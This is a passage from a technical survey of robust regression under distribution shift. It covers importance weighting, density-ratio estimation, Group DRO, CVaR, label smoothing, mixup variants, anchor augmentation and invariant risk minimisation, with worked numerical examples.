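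Vo also tested covariate shift by training a network to separate animals from vehicles while changing the proportions of cats and dogs. Weighting did not help, but this is weak evidence against weighting because all the models, including one trained without any shift, had an accuracy of about 0.503, close to guessing. Networks normally separate animals from vehicles easily, so something else was probably wrong with the experiment.

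Theory for classifiers also relies on properties that regression lacks. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain the role of weights through the margin, which is the distance between the examples and the boundary separating the classes. A regression model has no such boundary. Model size may matter in both classification and regression. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites work in which weights affected larger networks less than smaller ones, but that result is also for classification.

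### Many inputs, few effective examples

Even when a model responds to the weights, a few examples may carry most of the total weight. Maia Polo and Vicente measured this with the effective sample size as a share of n, the number of training examples. In large samples this share tends to 1/E_train[w(x)²], and they proved that adding input variables can never increase this limit.

The effective share can shrink very fast as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift moves the mean of each by half a standard deviation. The effective share is 78% with one input, 8% with ten, and about one part in 70 billion with a hundred. In a real sample with a hundred inputs, a few examples would carry nearly all the weight.

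Maia Polo and Vicente also relate the share to prediction error. They adapted an existing upper limit on how far the test risk can exceed the weighted training risk, which applies when losses lie between 0 and 1 and the ratio is known. The limit is proportional to 1/√share, so it doubles when the share falls to a quarter of its previous value. Offsetting that doubling would take more than six times as many examples, because the limit shrinks only as about n^(−3/8), where n is the number of examples. Since this is only an upper limit, a large value does not prove that the error is large.

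Estimating the ratio is also harder when there are many input variables, because the two distributions tend to be further apart. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two normal distributions centred at m and −m. The logarithm of the true ratio is a line with slope 2m. But if the samples from the two distributions don't overlap, the classifier can always reduce its loss by making the slope steeper, so the estimated slope grows without limit.

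*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) found that classifiers usually fail to estimate the density ratio p/q once the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average of log(p/q) over samples from p) exceeds about 20 nats. For the two normal distributions, the divergence reaches 20 nats when their means are about 6.3 standard deviations apart. A classifier can then be almost perfectly accurate while its estimated ratios are badly wrong. In one experiment, the sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

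To solve this, Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate datasets, each blending the two originals in different proportions. A separate classifier estimates the density ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplying these ratios gives the ratio between the two originals. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* argues that this creates another distribution shift, because each classifier is trained on one pair of blends but then applied to inputs from the original distributions. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments.

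Better estimates of the ratio would not make importance weighting work at such distances. For normal distributions that differ only in their means, the effective share is exp(−2D), where D is the divergence in nats. At 20 nats this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Even at 2 nats, where estimating the ratio may be quite feasible, it is under 2%. In this case, as the divergence grows, weighting leaves too few effective examples long before the classifier fails. The chain may still be useful for other purposes.

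### Weights in a learned representation

Some of the loss in effective sample size is avoidable. Suppose the worked example had another input that has nothing to do with y, a coin that shows heads in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The full density ratio would also correct for the coin, so the effective share would fall to 0.123 squared, and 100 examples would count as about 1.5. For any model that ignores the coin, weighting by x alone gives an equally valid estimate of the test risk and keeps the effective sample size at 12.

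For this reason, Maia Polo and Vicente recommend selecting features or reducing the number of dimensions before weighting. But removing an input that affects y can turn a covariate shift into a conditional shift.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to learned features. The method first uses the labelled training data to learn a short representation of x, designed to keep the information relevant to y. It then estimates the density ratio of the representations with a classifier and trains a weighted predictor on them. If the representation keeps everything in x that is relevant to y, the weighting identity still holds exactly. Each new weight is the average of the old weights over inputs with the same representation, so irrelevant variation cancels.

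The proven error bounds shrink as n^(−β/(2β+d)) with a d-dimensional representation and as n^(−β/(2β+p)) with all p inputs, where n is the number of examples and β measures the smoothness of the functions to be learned. With β = 2, d = 4 and p = 100, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples with the representation and 2⁵² times as many with all the inputs.

These bounds are for binary classification and assume that the representation keeps all relevant information. That is a strong assumption under shift, because a feature that hardly matters for the training inputs may be essential for the test inputs. Jiao and colleagues give a more general bound that accounts for lost information. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants, but all six test datasets were for classification, so its benefit for regression is still a conjecture.

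Fang, Lu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe the difficulty as circular, because estimating good weights requires good features, and learning good features for the test distribution requires weights. In their classification experiments, estimating the weights once, from features learned without weighting, was only slightly better than using no learned features. For each small batch, they therefore re-estimate the weights from the network's current outputs or losses before updating the network. Their method requires a small validation set from the test distribution. The version based on losses also requires labels for that set, which would not be available for an unsurveyed country.

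### Ratios without an upper limit

Theoretical work on weighting often assumes that the density ratio never exceeds some fixed value. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for regression with squared loss. In one of its examples, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the test density is −log x, so the ratio w grows without limit as x approaches 0. The effective sample size is still 50% of the training set, because it depends on the average of w² rather than its maximum, and very large ratios are rare.

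The method first estimates a relative ratio, which compares the test distribution with a mixture of both distributions:

φ = w / (αw + 1 − α)

where α is the test distribution's share of the mixture. This ratio can never exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5, ratios of 1/9, 9 and 99 become 0.2, 1.8 and 1.98. Converting back is delicate near the limit, since an estimate of 1.99 instead of 1.98 turns 99 into 199. The method therefore caps the estimate before converting it, at a level that depends on the sample size.

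Liu and colleagues proved that weighted regression with these estimates can reach optimal or nearly optimal convergence rates, provided that the number of unlabelled inputs grows as a power of the number of labelled examples and the average of w raised to some power above 2 is finite. These results are for kernel methods, which predict from measured similarities between inputs. They are consistent with the theorem on generalised reweighting because these methods use a penalty, early stopping or a similar device to avoid an exact fit. According to Jiao and colleagues, earlier kernel theory includes conditions under which learning achieves the best possible rate without weighting.

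There is much less theory for deep regression. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (2026) cites only three earlier studies on this and notes that all of them assume independent observations. Minute-by-minute sensor readings from a ship, for example, are not independent.

In *Robust Covariate Shift Regression*, Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016) reject reweighting, arguing that it relies on strong assumptions, extrapolates heavily and can produce large errors. They instead build the uncertainty caused by the biased sample into the regression model to make it robust to that uncertainty, and they report benefits on several regression tasks. The criticism is fair when a few examples carry most of the weight, because the weighted fit then treats those few as representative of a large part of the test distribution.

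### Weights for target shift

Under target shift, an example's weight depends on its target value through η(y) = p_test(y)/p_train(y). The case for weighting is stronger than under covariate shift because p(y | x) normally changes along with p(y). Even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited unweighted training data would then learn the wrong relation for the test distribution.

The difficulty is that the test values of y are unknown, so their distribution has to come from the test inputs. *Learning under Target Shift* derives the connection:

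p_test(x)/p_train(x) = ∫ η(y) p_train(y | x) dy

The density ratio for an input x is the average of η over the target values that occur with x in training, so η can be estimated from labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. The method fits η so that many functions of x have similar averages over the weighted training inputs and the test inputs.

Suppose, for example, that rich and poor villages are equally common in training, and that 80% of rich villages and 20% of poor ones have metal roofs. If 65% of villages in a new country have metal roofs, and only the share of rich villages has changed, that share must be 75%. The weights are then 1.5 for rich villages and 0.5 for poor ones.

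The estimate's accuracy depends on how strongly metal roofs are linked to wealth. Here, an error of two percentage points in the share of metal roofs would shift the estimated share of rich villages by about three points. If 55% of rich villages and 45% of poor ones had metal roofs, the same error would shift it by 20 points.

The problem is worse when wealth is continuous, because η could rise and fall sharply between neighbouring levels that look alike in the images, and these changes would cancel in the integral without affecting the distribution of inputs. *Learning under Target Shift* deals with this by favouring smooth functions η, and proves that the error of the estimate shrinks as n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where a larger ι means a smoother ratio. With ι = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples. The weighted regression that follows achieves the best rates known for ordinary kernel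 regression if there are enough examples for this step; otherwise, the error in the ratio dominates. Simpler schemes avoid estimating the ratio and give more weight to target values that are rare in training, however common they are at test time.

An exact fit would cancel the benefit of these weights too. For the image shared by villages with wealth −0.5 and +0.5, the best prediction in the richer country was 0.25, the average of the two values with weights of 0.5 and 1.5. A network can learn this average only if it treats such villages as alike. If it uses small differences between their images to reproduce each village's own value, the weights no longer affect its predictions for them.

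## Weighting for the worst group and for rare target values

Density-ratio weights require at least some unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. A team that builds a wealth model before knowing which country will need it has no such inputs. The team can still weight the training examples by group, by loss or by how rare their target values are, but each option relies on an assumption about the test distribution instead of data from it.

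### The robust objective and Group DRO

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) states that assumption as a set U of distributions that might occur at test time. It then picks the parameters θ with the lowest loss on the worst distribution in the set:

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[L(f(x), y)]

If U contains only the training distribution, this is the risk that ERM estimates. A larger set protects against more shifts but usually reduces accuracy on the training distribution.

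In Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, U contains every mixture of the training groups, such as countries. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst group. The inner maximum is therefore just the largest group loss, L_g. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, starts with equal weights, and alternates between two updates:

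1. Multiply each q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Take a gradient step on θ that reduces the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose two countries have losses of 1.0 and 0.25, and the step size η is 1. The multipliers are 2.72 and 1.28, so the weights move from 0.5 each to about 0.68 and 0.32. If the losses stayed the same, the next update would move them to 0.82 and 0.18. Step sizes are usually much smaller. Xu and colleagues used 0.01, which would move the weights only to 0.502 and 0.498.

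The weight need not all end up on one group, because the losses change as the model learns. In the earlier example, the line f(x) = ax is fitted to two groups, with 90 training examples at x = 1, y = 1 and 10 at x = 2, y = 4. ERM gives a slope of 1.31 and squared errors of 0.09 and 1.92. Group DRO's solution is a slope of 1.67, where both errors are 0.44. The rare group then has a third of the weight, instead of the tenth it has under ERM.

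This protection covers mixtures of the training groups, so it suits subpopulation shift. It doesn't cover a new country unless that country resembles such a mixture. It also doesn't cover a combination of wealth level and country that has no training examples, because the loss for that group can't be measured.

### How noise misleads Group DRO in regression

Under squared loss, a group's loss is the variance of its noise, which no model can remove, plus the model's excess error. Suppose the first country's loss of 1.0 is 0.9 noise and 0.1 excess error, while the second's loss of 0.25 is 0.05 noise and 0.2 excess error. The model can improve more on the second country, but Group DRO shifts weight to the first because its loss is higher. Even the best possible model would have a loss of 0.9 on the first country, so the second country's loss could more than triple without affecting the objective.

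Unlike label noise in classification, noise in a regression target has no upper limit, and one group can easily have several times the noise variance of another. In PovertyMap, Group DRO with urban and rural groups could give rural areas extra weight partly because their recorded locations are less accurate.

A possible remedy is to subtract each group's lowest achievable loss from its loss. In the example, this would leave 0.1 and 0.2, and the second country would correctly gain weight. But the lowest achievable loss is unknown, and it is hard to estimate for a country with 97 training images, like Togo in Xu and colleagues' version of PovertyMap.

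### Weights from individual losses

Without group labels, the weights can depend on each example's loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples. It equals the worst-case average loss when U contains every reweighting that gives no example more than 1/α times its ordinary weight. If four examples have losses of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their average is 1.5, and the CVaR is 2.5 for α = 0.5 and 4 for α = 0.25. Any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the data has an average loss no higher than the CVaR, even if nobody has identified it.

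CVaR ignores every example outside the worst fraction. A smoother version allows any weights pᵢ that add up to 1 but subtracts a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the weights from equal weights. For fixed losses ℓᵢ, the worst-case weights are

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/λ)

With λ = 1, losses of 1.0 and 0.25 again give weights of 0.68 and 0.32. Unlike Group DRO's weights, which build up from step to step, these depend only on the current losses. Of the four losses above, the largest gets 39% of the weight with λ = 5 and 90% with λ = 1.

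Training in small batches complicates this, because the denominator is a sum over the whole dataset. A common shortcut computes the weights within each batch. In the extreme case of one example per batch, that example always has a weight of 1, and the method reduces to ERM. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, avoid the problem by minimising an average over examples, with an extra number c that the algorithm learns along with the model:

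(1/n) Σ [c + (λ/ρ) log(1 + ρ exp((ℓᵢ − c)/λ))]

Any random batch gives an unbiased estimate of this average's gradient, and no example can have more than 1/ρ times its ordinary weight. The objective approaches the KL version, up to a constant, as ρ shrinks, and it approaches CVaR with α = ρ as λ shrinks.

They tested it on predicting income in the United States. The training data included 95% of the records from California and 10% of those from Mississippi, and the rest formed the test set. For the racial group with the largest error, the root mean squared error was $75,800 with the batch shortcut and $74,700 with the new objective at ρ = 0.1. A different setting of ρ reached a lower value of the KL objective, but its overall error was higher, at $62,100 against $60,300. Minimising the robust objective more accurately therefore did not ensure better predictions. The comparison included no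 model trained by ERM, so it can't show whether either robust method helped with the shift between states.

Noise is a greater danger when weighting individual examples by their loss than in Group DRO, because a group's loss averages over many examples, while a single wrong target value can produce a huge loss. In *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of noise by corrupting some of the training labels. In a face classification task with a noise rate of 0.1, CVaR gave the corrupted examples about twice their proportional share of the weight.

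Their own method gave those examples almost exactly their proportional share. A second network scores the examples, and the scores become weights that sum to 1 within each domain. A noisy domain therefore cannot gain weight at the expense of the others, although noisy examples can still gain weight inside it. A KL penalty limits how much the weights concentrate on a few examples. In a synthetic classification task with a fast-learning scoring network, the effective sample size was 0.09% of the data with a weak penalty and 95% with a strong one.

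The effect on regression accuracy is less clear. Wang and colleagues predicted house prices with corrupted training targets, combining every kind of weighting with the same penalty for invariance across domains. These are the mean squared errors in the worst domain:

| Noise rate | Equal weights | CVaR | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.684 | 0.636 |
| 0.4 | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.643 |

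The order of the methods reverses between the rows, and the standard deviations across five runs, from 0.05 to 0.16, are larger than most of the differences. With equal weights, the error was lower at the higher noise rate, another sign that these results are too variable to rank the methods.

### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

CVaR and KL objectives only reweight the training examples, so no distribution in U includes an input that is absent from training. Wasserstein DRO allows new inputs because its U contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance δ of the training distribution. This distance measures how far one must move the examples to turn one distribution into the other.

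For linear regression with squared loss, if only the inputs may move, the worst-case loss has a simple form:

(√MSE + δ‖b‖)²

Here MSE is the mean squared training error and ‖b‖ is the size of the model's weight vector. With δ = 0.1, a model with an MSE of 1 and ‖b‖ = 2 has a worst-case loss of 1.44. A model with a slightly lower MSE of 0.90 but ‖b‖ = 4 has a higher worst-case loss of 1.82. Robustness to small shifts in the inputs therefore amounts to a penalty on large weights.

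*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks, for which this exact equivalence generally fails. The worst-case loss is then at most the average loss plus δ times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the inputs and target values. The paper also proves that, when the loss is the absolute error, the model's excess loss on any distribution in U is at most its excess worst-case loss plus 4δ. More training data can shrink the excess worst-case loss but not the 4δ term.

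Ignoring a logarithmic factor, their bound on the excess worst-case loss shrinks as n^(−β/(2d+3β)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of inputs and β measures the smoothness of the true function. If β = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as many examples with four inputs and 2¹⁰³ times as many with 100 inputs, so the bound gives no practical guarantee for images.

### Weights for rare target values

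Another approach assumes that every target value matters equally at test time, however rare it is in training. It divides the range of target values into bins and gives each example the weight 1/n_b, where n_b is the number of training examples in its bin. These inverse-frequency weights are correct under target shift when the test distribution is spread evenly over the non-empty bins.

Full inverse weights, 1/n_b, can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If one bin has 400 examples and another has 4, each example in the small bin counts 100 times as much as one in the large bin, and the effective sample size is about 16. Square-root weights, 1/√n_b, reduce that ratio to 10 and give an effective sample size of 242. On UTKFace, the age dataset in the suite by Xu and colleagues, overall error was higher with full inverse weights than with ERM, and slightly lower with square-root weights.

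Both schemes treat the bins as unrelated, even though photographs of 40-year-olds are informative about 41-year-olds. Label distribution smoothing (LDS), which Yang and colleagues proposed for imbalanced regression, replaces each count with a weighted average of that count and its neighbours, then bases the example weights on the smoothed counts. Suppose three neighbouring bins hold 10, 0 and 10 examples, with nothing on either side, and the smoothing weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The smoothed counts are then 5, 5 and 5, and the empty bin's count comes entirely from its neighbours.

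An empty bin has no examples to weight, so smoothing can help it only by raising the weight of examples in the bins beside it. In a long row of bins with 10 examples each and one gap, the bins next to the gap have a smoothed count of 7.5, so inverse weighting gives their examples a third more weight than the others. Smoothing also prevents extreme weights. Without it, a lone example between two bins of 100 would get 100 times the weight of its neighbours' examples. With it, the lone example's bin has a smoothed count of 50.5, and the example gets about 1.5 times their weight if the bins beyond them also hold 100 examples.

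### L-MDS and F-MDS

LDS uses only the target value, so it can miss rare combinations of target value and spurious attribute. For example, a wealth index of 1 might be common overall but almost absent in one country. Xu and colleagues designed two methods for this problem, label multi-dimensional scaling (L-MDS) and feature multi-dimensional scaling (F-MDS). Both smooth the counts across target values and across values of the spurious attribute, here the country.

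1. Apply LDS separately within each country a, giving a smoothed density p̂_a(y). An example's first weight is 1/p̂_a(y)^κ, where κ is 1 for full inverse weights and 1/2 for square-root weights.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of countries. L-MDS uses the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of target values. If two countries have the same distribution of wealth except that one is richer by 0.5 throughout, the distance is 0.5. F-MDS instead averages the network's representations of each country's images, after scaling each representation to length 1, and takes the distance between the averages.
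3. Place the countries as points on a plane so that the distances between the points match those from step 2 as closely as possible. This is multi-dimensional scaling.
4. Turn the distances D on the plane into affinities, exp(−D²/2τ²), where τ is the median distance between countries. Rescale each country's affinities, including the one with itself, to add up to 1.
5. For each bin, replace a country's count with the average of all countries' counts, weighted by these affinities. If the result is ñ, the example's second weight is 1/ñ^κ.
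6. Multiply the two weights, and train the network on the weighted absolute loss.

L-MDS computes its weights once, before training. F-MDS recomputes them at intervals, because the representations change as the network learns.

The affinities in step 4 fall slowly with distance. At the median distance, the affinity is still exp(−1/2), or 0.61, times a country's affinity with itself. With 20 countries, a typical country's own count therefore makes up less than a tenth of its smoothed count. The second weight mostly reflects how rare a target value is across all countries, with a moderate tilt towards similar ones, so the first weight has to account for what is unusual within a country. Multiplying the two weights also makes the reweighting stronger than a single square-root weight would. If one target value is 100 times rarer than another by both measures, each square-root weight is 10 times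 larger and their product is 100 times larger.

Xu and colleagues motivate the sharing with an experiment on coloured images of a rotated digit. The network's representations of two colours were mixed or close together when the colours had similar distributions of angles, and formed separate clusters when the distributions differed. This shows that distributions of target values influence the representations, but groups with similar distributions can still have different relations between x and y. For example, metal roofs could indicate wealth in one country and poverty in another, and L-MDS would still pool the two countries' counts if their distributions of wealth were the same.

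The gains depend somewhat on the amount of smoothing. Over nine settings on UTKFace, L-MDS had an overall error of 7.27 to 7.41 years, compared with 7.39 for ERM. Xu and colleagues describe a single setting for all three image datasets, but their main L-MDS results match runs with a different smoothing width for each dataset.

Both methods require the value of the spurious attribute for every training example, but not for test examples. They can therefore be used only if someone has suspected that the attribute could mislead the model and has recorded it.

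### Learning the weights

Learning weights from their effect on held-out data can reduce the need for group labels. *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proposed MAPLE, which sets aside a validation set and solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a network on the weighted training examples. The outer problem is to find weights that give the trained network a low robust loss on the validation set. If that loss is CVaR, neither problem uses group labels for the training examples.

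To update the weights, MAPLE estimates how a small change in each one would affect the robust validation loss R. It uses only the last step of inner training, in which raising wᵢ moves the parameters further along −∇ℓᵢ, the direction that reduces example i's loss. This lowers R when ∇ℓᵢ and ∇R point in similar directions and raises R when they point in opposing directions, so MAPLE increases wᵢ in the first case and decreases it in the second.

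In the straight-line example, suppose the validation set has the same 90:10 mix and α is 0.1. At ERM's slope of 1.31, the worst tenth of the validation examples are those at x = 2, and their loss falls if the slope rises. Training examples at x = 2 push the slope up, so MAPLE gives more weight to them and less to those at x = 1. The best slope is 1.67, the same as for Group DRO, though MAPLE uses no group labels.

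Zhou and colleagues proved that, for linear models with squared loss and unlimited data, some weighting of the data makes the model ignore the spurious features. The proof requires every combination of relevant features, spurious features and target value to occur in training with positive density. Regression datasets where some combinations have no examples, such as those in the suite by Xu and colleagues, may violate this condition.

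They also argue that learning weights is less likely to overfit than applying a robust objective directly to the network, because there are fewer weights than parameters. Their error bound grows with √(ln|W|/n), where |W| is the number of possible sets of weights and n is the number of validation examples. But |W| grows exponentially with the size of the training set. If each weight can take ten values and a tenth of the data is used for validation, this part of the bound is more than six times the largest possible change in the validation loss, so the bound is too loose to explain why the method works.

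The experiments gave stronger support, though the main ones were all on classification. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, MAPLE's worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 75.9% for training directly on CVaR and 91.4% for Group DRO, which used the group labels. In another experiment, on photographs of faces, the learned weights were unequal across groups, as in the straight-line example, with four groups getting about 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the total weight. MAPLE takes a lot of computation because each update of the weights involves training a network from a new random start.

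Regression could make the outer problem harder because the worst validation losses may come mainly from noisy target values. Some would be too high and others too low, so their gradients would largely cancel and give little guidance about the weights. If the inner network fits its training examples exactly, the sizes of the positive weights may also stop mattering, as the theorem on generalised reweighting predicts. MAPLE can still change the result by setting some weights to zero, which removes those examples from training.

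Another option is to infer the groups. Wang and colleagues used the year of construction to assign houses to domains without domain labels, and their method had a mean squared error of 0.408. When they shuffled the years, the error rose to 0.512. Their approach does not need predefined groups, but it does need a recorded variable related to them.

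## Robust training methods that do not weight examples

Reweighting changes only how much each training example counts. Methods that do not weight examples instead create new ones, add a penalty to the loss, change the network's representation or inputs, or, in the case of SpAR, adjust the last layer after training. Some of these methods need only the ordinary training set, while others also need domain labels, unlabelled test inputs or a location for every image.

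### Mixing examples

Mixup trains a network on blends of training examples. It picks two examples at random, draws a share s between 0 and 1, and computes

x̃ = s xᵢ + (1 − s) xⱼ,  ỹ = s yᵢ + (1 − s) yⱼ

In classification, an equal blend of a cat and a dog gets the label "half cat, half dog", which is a fair description. In regression, ỹ should be the true value for x̃, but in general this holds only if y is a linear function of x. If y = x², an equal blend of x = 0 and x = 2 gives x = 1 with a target of 2, but the true value is 1. The error can be larger for angles. Chairs at 10° and 350° face almost the same way, but their equal blend gets a target of 180°, which is nearly the opposite direction.

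C-Mixup, the method that Yao and colleagues proposed along with RCF-MNIST, blends examples whose target values are close. Given example i, it picks a partner j with probability

P(j | i) ∝ exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²/2σ²)

where the bandwidth σ sets how close is close enough. Take a village with a wealth index of 0, a bandwidth of 0.5, and three possible partners at 0.1, 0.5 and 2. Their probabilities are 62%, 38% and 0.02%. According to Yao and colleagues, a very large bandwidth gives results close to ordinary mixup and a very small one gives results close to ERM.

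The method compares target values rather than inputs because pixel distance is a poor guide to which pictures will blend sensibly. Among three pairs of pictures of rotated objects, two were almost equally far apart in pixels, but only one of those two gave a sensible blend.

Blending two examples with similar target values can still produce a wrong target value. On the curve y = x², the points x = −2 and x = 2 both have the target value 4, so C-Mixup readily pairs them. Their equal blend is x = 0 with a target value of 4, but the correct value is 0. Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, point out that the strategy is valid only if the target value changes monotonically with the input. Errors in the recorded target values also make C-Mixup pair the wrong examples, a problem that *RC-Mixup* (2024) tries to correct.

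### When mixing cancels domain information

C-Mixup needs no domain labels, but Yao and colleagues argue that it removes information about domains anyway. Split each input into features z that determine y and irrelevant features a that vary between domains. Suppose that for every example (z, a) in one domain, the other domain has a counterpart with nearly the same z and with −a in place of a. The two have nearly the same target value, so C-Mixup tends to pair them. The blend keeps z, while the irrelevant part becomes

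s a − (1 − s) a = (2s − 1) a

which is zero for an equal blend. If s is uniform between 0 and 1, the variance of the irrelevant features falls to a third.

The theorem for C-Mixup covers linear models under covariate shift, with a bandwidth small enough that counterparts are nearly always mixed with each other. It also assumes a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, shrinking *a* would leave its weight poorly determined, and test inputs that vary more along *a* would produce spectral inflation. According to the theorem, C-Mixup then has a lower error than ordinary mixup or mixing by input similarity. The theorem does not compare C-Mixup with ERM.

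Blending examples can cancel irrelevant features only if those features average out at every target value. In RCF-MNIST they do not, because the average red intensity rises with the angle. Blending pictures with the same angle keeps that average but reduces the variation around it, so colour becomes a better predictor of the angle. With equal blends, the squared correlation between colour and angle rises from 0.36 to 0.53. C-Mixup still had a lower error than ERM on this dataset in experiments by Yao and colleagues, but cancellation is probably not the reason.

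Cancellation also requires the blended examples to come from different domains. If one country is much richer than the rest, most villages similar in wealth to one of its villages are in that same country, and blending them leaves the country's characteristic features intact.

### Anchor Data Augmentation

Anchor Data Augmentation (ADA) adapts anchor regression, a method for linear models that uses variables called anchors to describe how the training data vary between sources. The simplest anchor is a group label, such as the country. If rᵢ is the prediction error on example i and r̄ᵢ is the average error in its group, anchor regression minimises

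Σ (rᵢ − r̄ᵢ)² + γ Σ r̄ᵢ²

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors shared by a whole group more heavily. Suppose one model has errors of 1 and 3 in one country and −1 and −3 in another, while a second model has larger individual errors that average zero in each country and whose squares sum to 30. With γ = 1, the first model has the lower loss, 20 against 30. With γ = 3, its loss rises to 52, while the second model's stays at 30. The solution minimises the worst-case error when the anchors shift the data by up to a given amount, so it suits test groups that differ from the training groups in the same directions as the training groups differ from each other, but by more.

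One can also get this solution by changing the data and running ordinary least squares, and ADA turns that into a way of making new examples. It forms groups with k-means, an algorithm that clusters examples around a chosen number of centres, and draws γ at random for each batch, between 1/α and α. Schneider and colleagues rescale the changed data to suit curved relations. For a cluster centred at (x̄, ȳ), their formulas reduce to

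x̃ = x̄ + (x − x̄)/√γ,  ỹ = ȳ + (y − ȳ)/√γ

If the centre is (2, 5), the example (4, 9) moves to (3, 7) when γ = 4 and to (6, 13) when γ = 1/4. Values of γ below 1 can therefore create examples outside the range of the cluster, whereas blending two examples never does. On a curve, the new target values are accurate only if the clusters are small. With 30 points on a cosine, 12 clusters gave more accurate new examples than five did.

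For a linear model with fixed clusters, averaging over the random γ gives anchor regression with a single, moderate γ, about 1.35 when α = 4 and 2.15 when α = 10, because the draws below 1 partly offset the larger ones. ADA therefore protects against smaller shifts than anchor regression would at ADA's largest γ. It needs neither domain labels nor test inputs, but it assumes that the clusters reflect the differences that matter at test time. For example, clusters of satellite images might separate desert from forest but capture little of how countries differ in wealth.

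### Resampling hidden in the choice of pairs

Choosing which examples to mix also changes how often each one appears. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, studied methods that choose pairs by class or domain. Suppose 80% of examples belong to class A and 20% to class B, and every pair must contain both classes. The first member of a pair is from A 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so overall the classes appear equally often. Teney and colleagues proved that with more than two classes, this rule never makes the class proportions less even. Sampling some examples more often has the same average effect on training as giving them larger weights, so choosing pairs this way is partly a form of reweighting.

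To measure the contribution of resampling, they trained networks on the chosen pairs without mixing them. On Waterbirds, the best form of selective mixup did no better than the best plain resampling. On a set of online comments, the best rule for choosing pairs worked even better without mixing. Mixing helped on some datasets. For yearbook portraits, pairing examples of the same class improved accuracy, even though this rule does not by itself change the class proportions.

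The resampling helped because the classes were more balanced in the test data than in training. In hospital records, for example, the larger class made up 78% of the training set and 67% of the test set. When Teney and colleagues swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook data, which made the classes less balanced in the test data than in training, methods that had improved accuracy reduced it.

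All five datasets were for classification, so the finding does not carry over directly to C-Mixup, which pairs examples with similar target values. This resembles the same-class rule, but that rule has no resampling effect, while C-Mixup slightly favours common target values. Suppose ten examples have the same value and an eleventh lies one bandwidth away. If examples can be their own partners, C-Mixup picks the eleventh as a partner about 0.7 times as often as uniform sampling would. Any gain on rare target values would therefore have to come from blending the examples. Training on C-Mixup's pairs without blending them would test this.

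### Invariant risk minimisation

Augmentation leaves the training objective unchanged. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead adds a penalty to it, which requires domain labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate its purpose with a regression problem. One input, x₁, is a cause of y, and the other, x₂, is an effect:

y = x₁ + noise with variance v,  x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

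The variance of x₁ is also v, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Since x₂ is close to y, least squares on the pooled data gives it a weight of about 0.94 and x₁ about 0.06. The mean squared error is then about 0.9 in both domains. Using x₁ alone, with a weight of 1, gives errors of 10 and 20. But if the noise in x₂ had a variance of 100 in a new domain with v = 10, the pooled model's error would rise to about 88, while the error from x₁ alone would stay at 10.

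Reweighting the two domains does not avoid this, because least squares gives x₂ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95 whatever the weights. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a predictor with the lowest worst-domain error is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain errors. Group DRO is therefore no better than fixed weights at detecting that x₂ is unreliable.

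IRM looks for a representation on which the same last layer is optimal in every domain. The practical version, IRMv1, checks only whether multiplying the predictions by some number w would reduce the error in a domain. With R_e for the loss in domain e and λ for the strength of the penalty, it minimises

Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ (∂R_e(w f)/∂w at w = 1)²]

Under squared loss, the derivative is 2E_e[f(x)(f(x) − y)]. If the prediction uses x₂ alone, the derivative is zero at a weight of 0.952 in one domain and 0.976 in the other, so no single nonzero weight avoids the penalty in both. Apart from always predicting zero, the only linear predictor with no penalty in either domain uses x₁ alone, with a weight of 1.

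IRM needs several training domains but no test inputs. It assumes that the average y given some representation of the input is the same in every domain, although the noise around that average may differ. The theory for linear models requires the number of domains to grow with the number of parameters in the representation. This would be a severe restriction for PovertyMap, which has 13 or 14 training countries, but Arjovsky and colleagues found that two domains were enough in many of their experiments. Their theory gives no such guarantee for nonlinear models. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear classifier that incurs almost no penalty in training but relies on domain-specific features in new domains far from the training ones.

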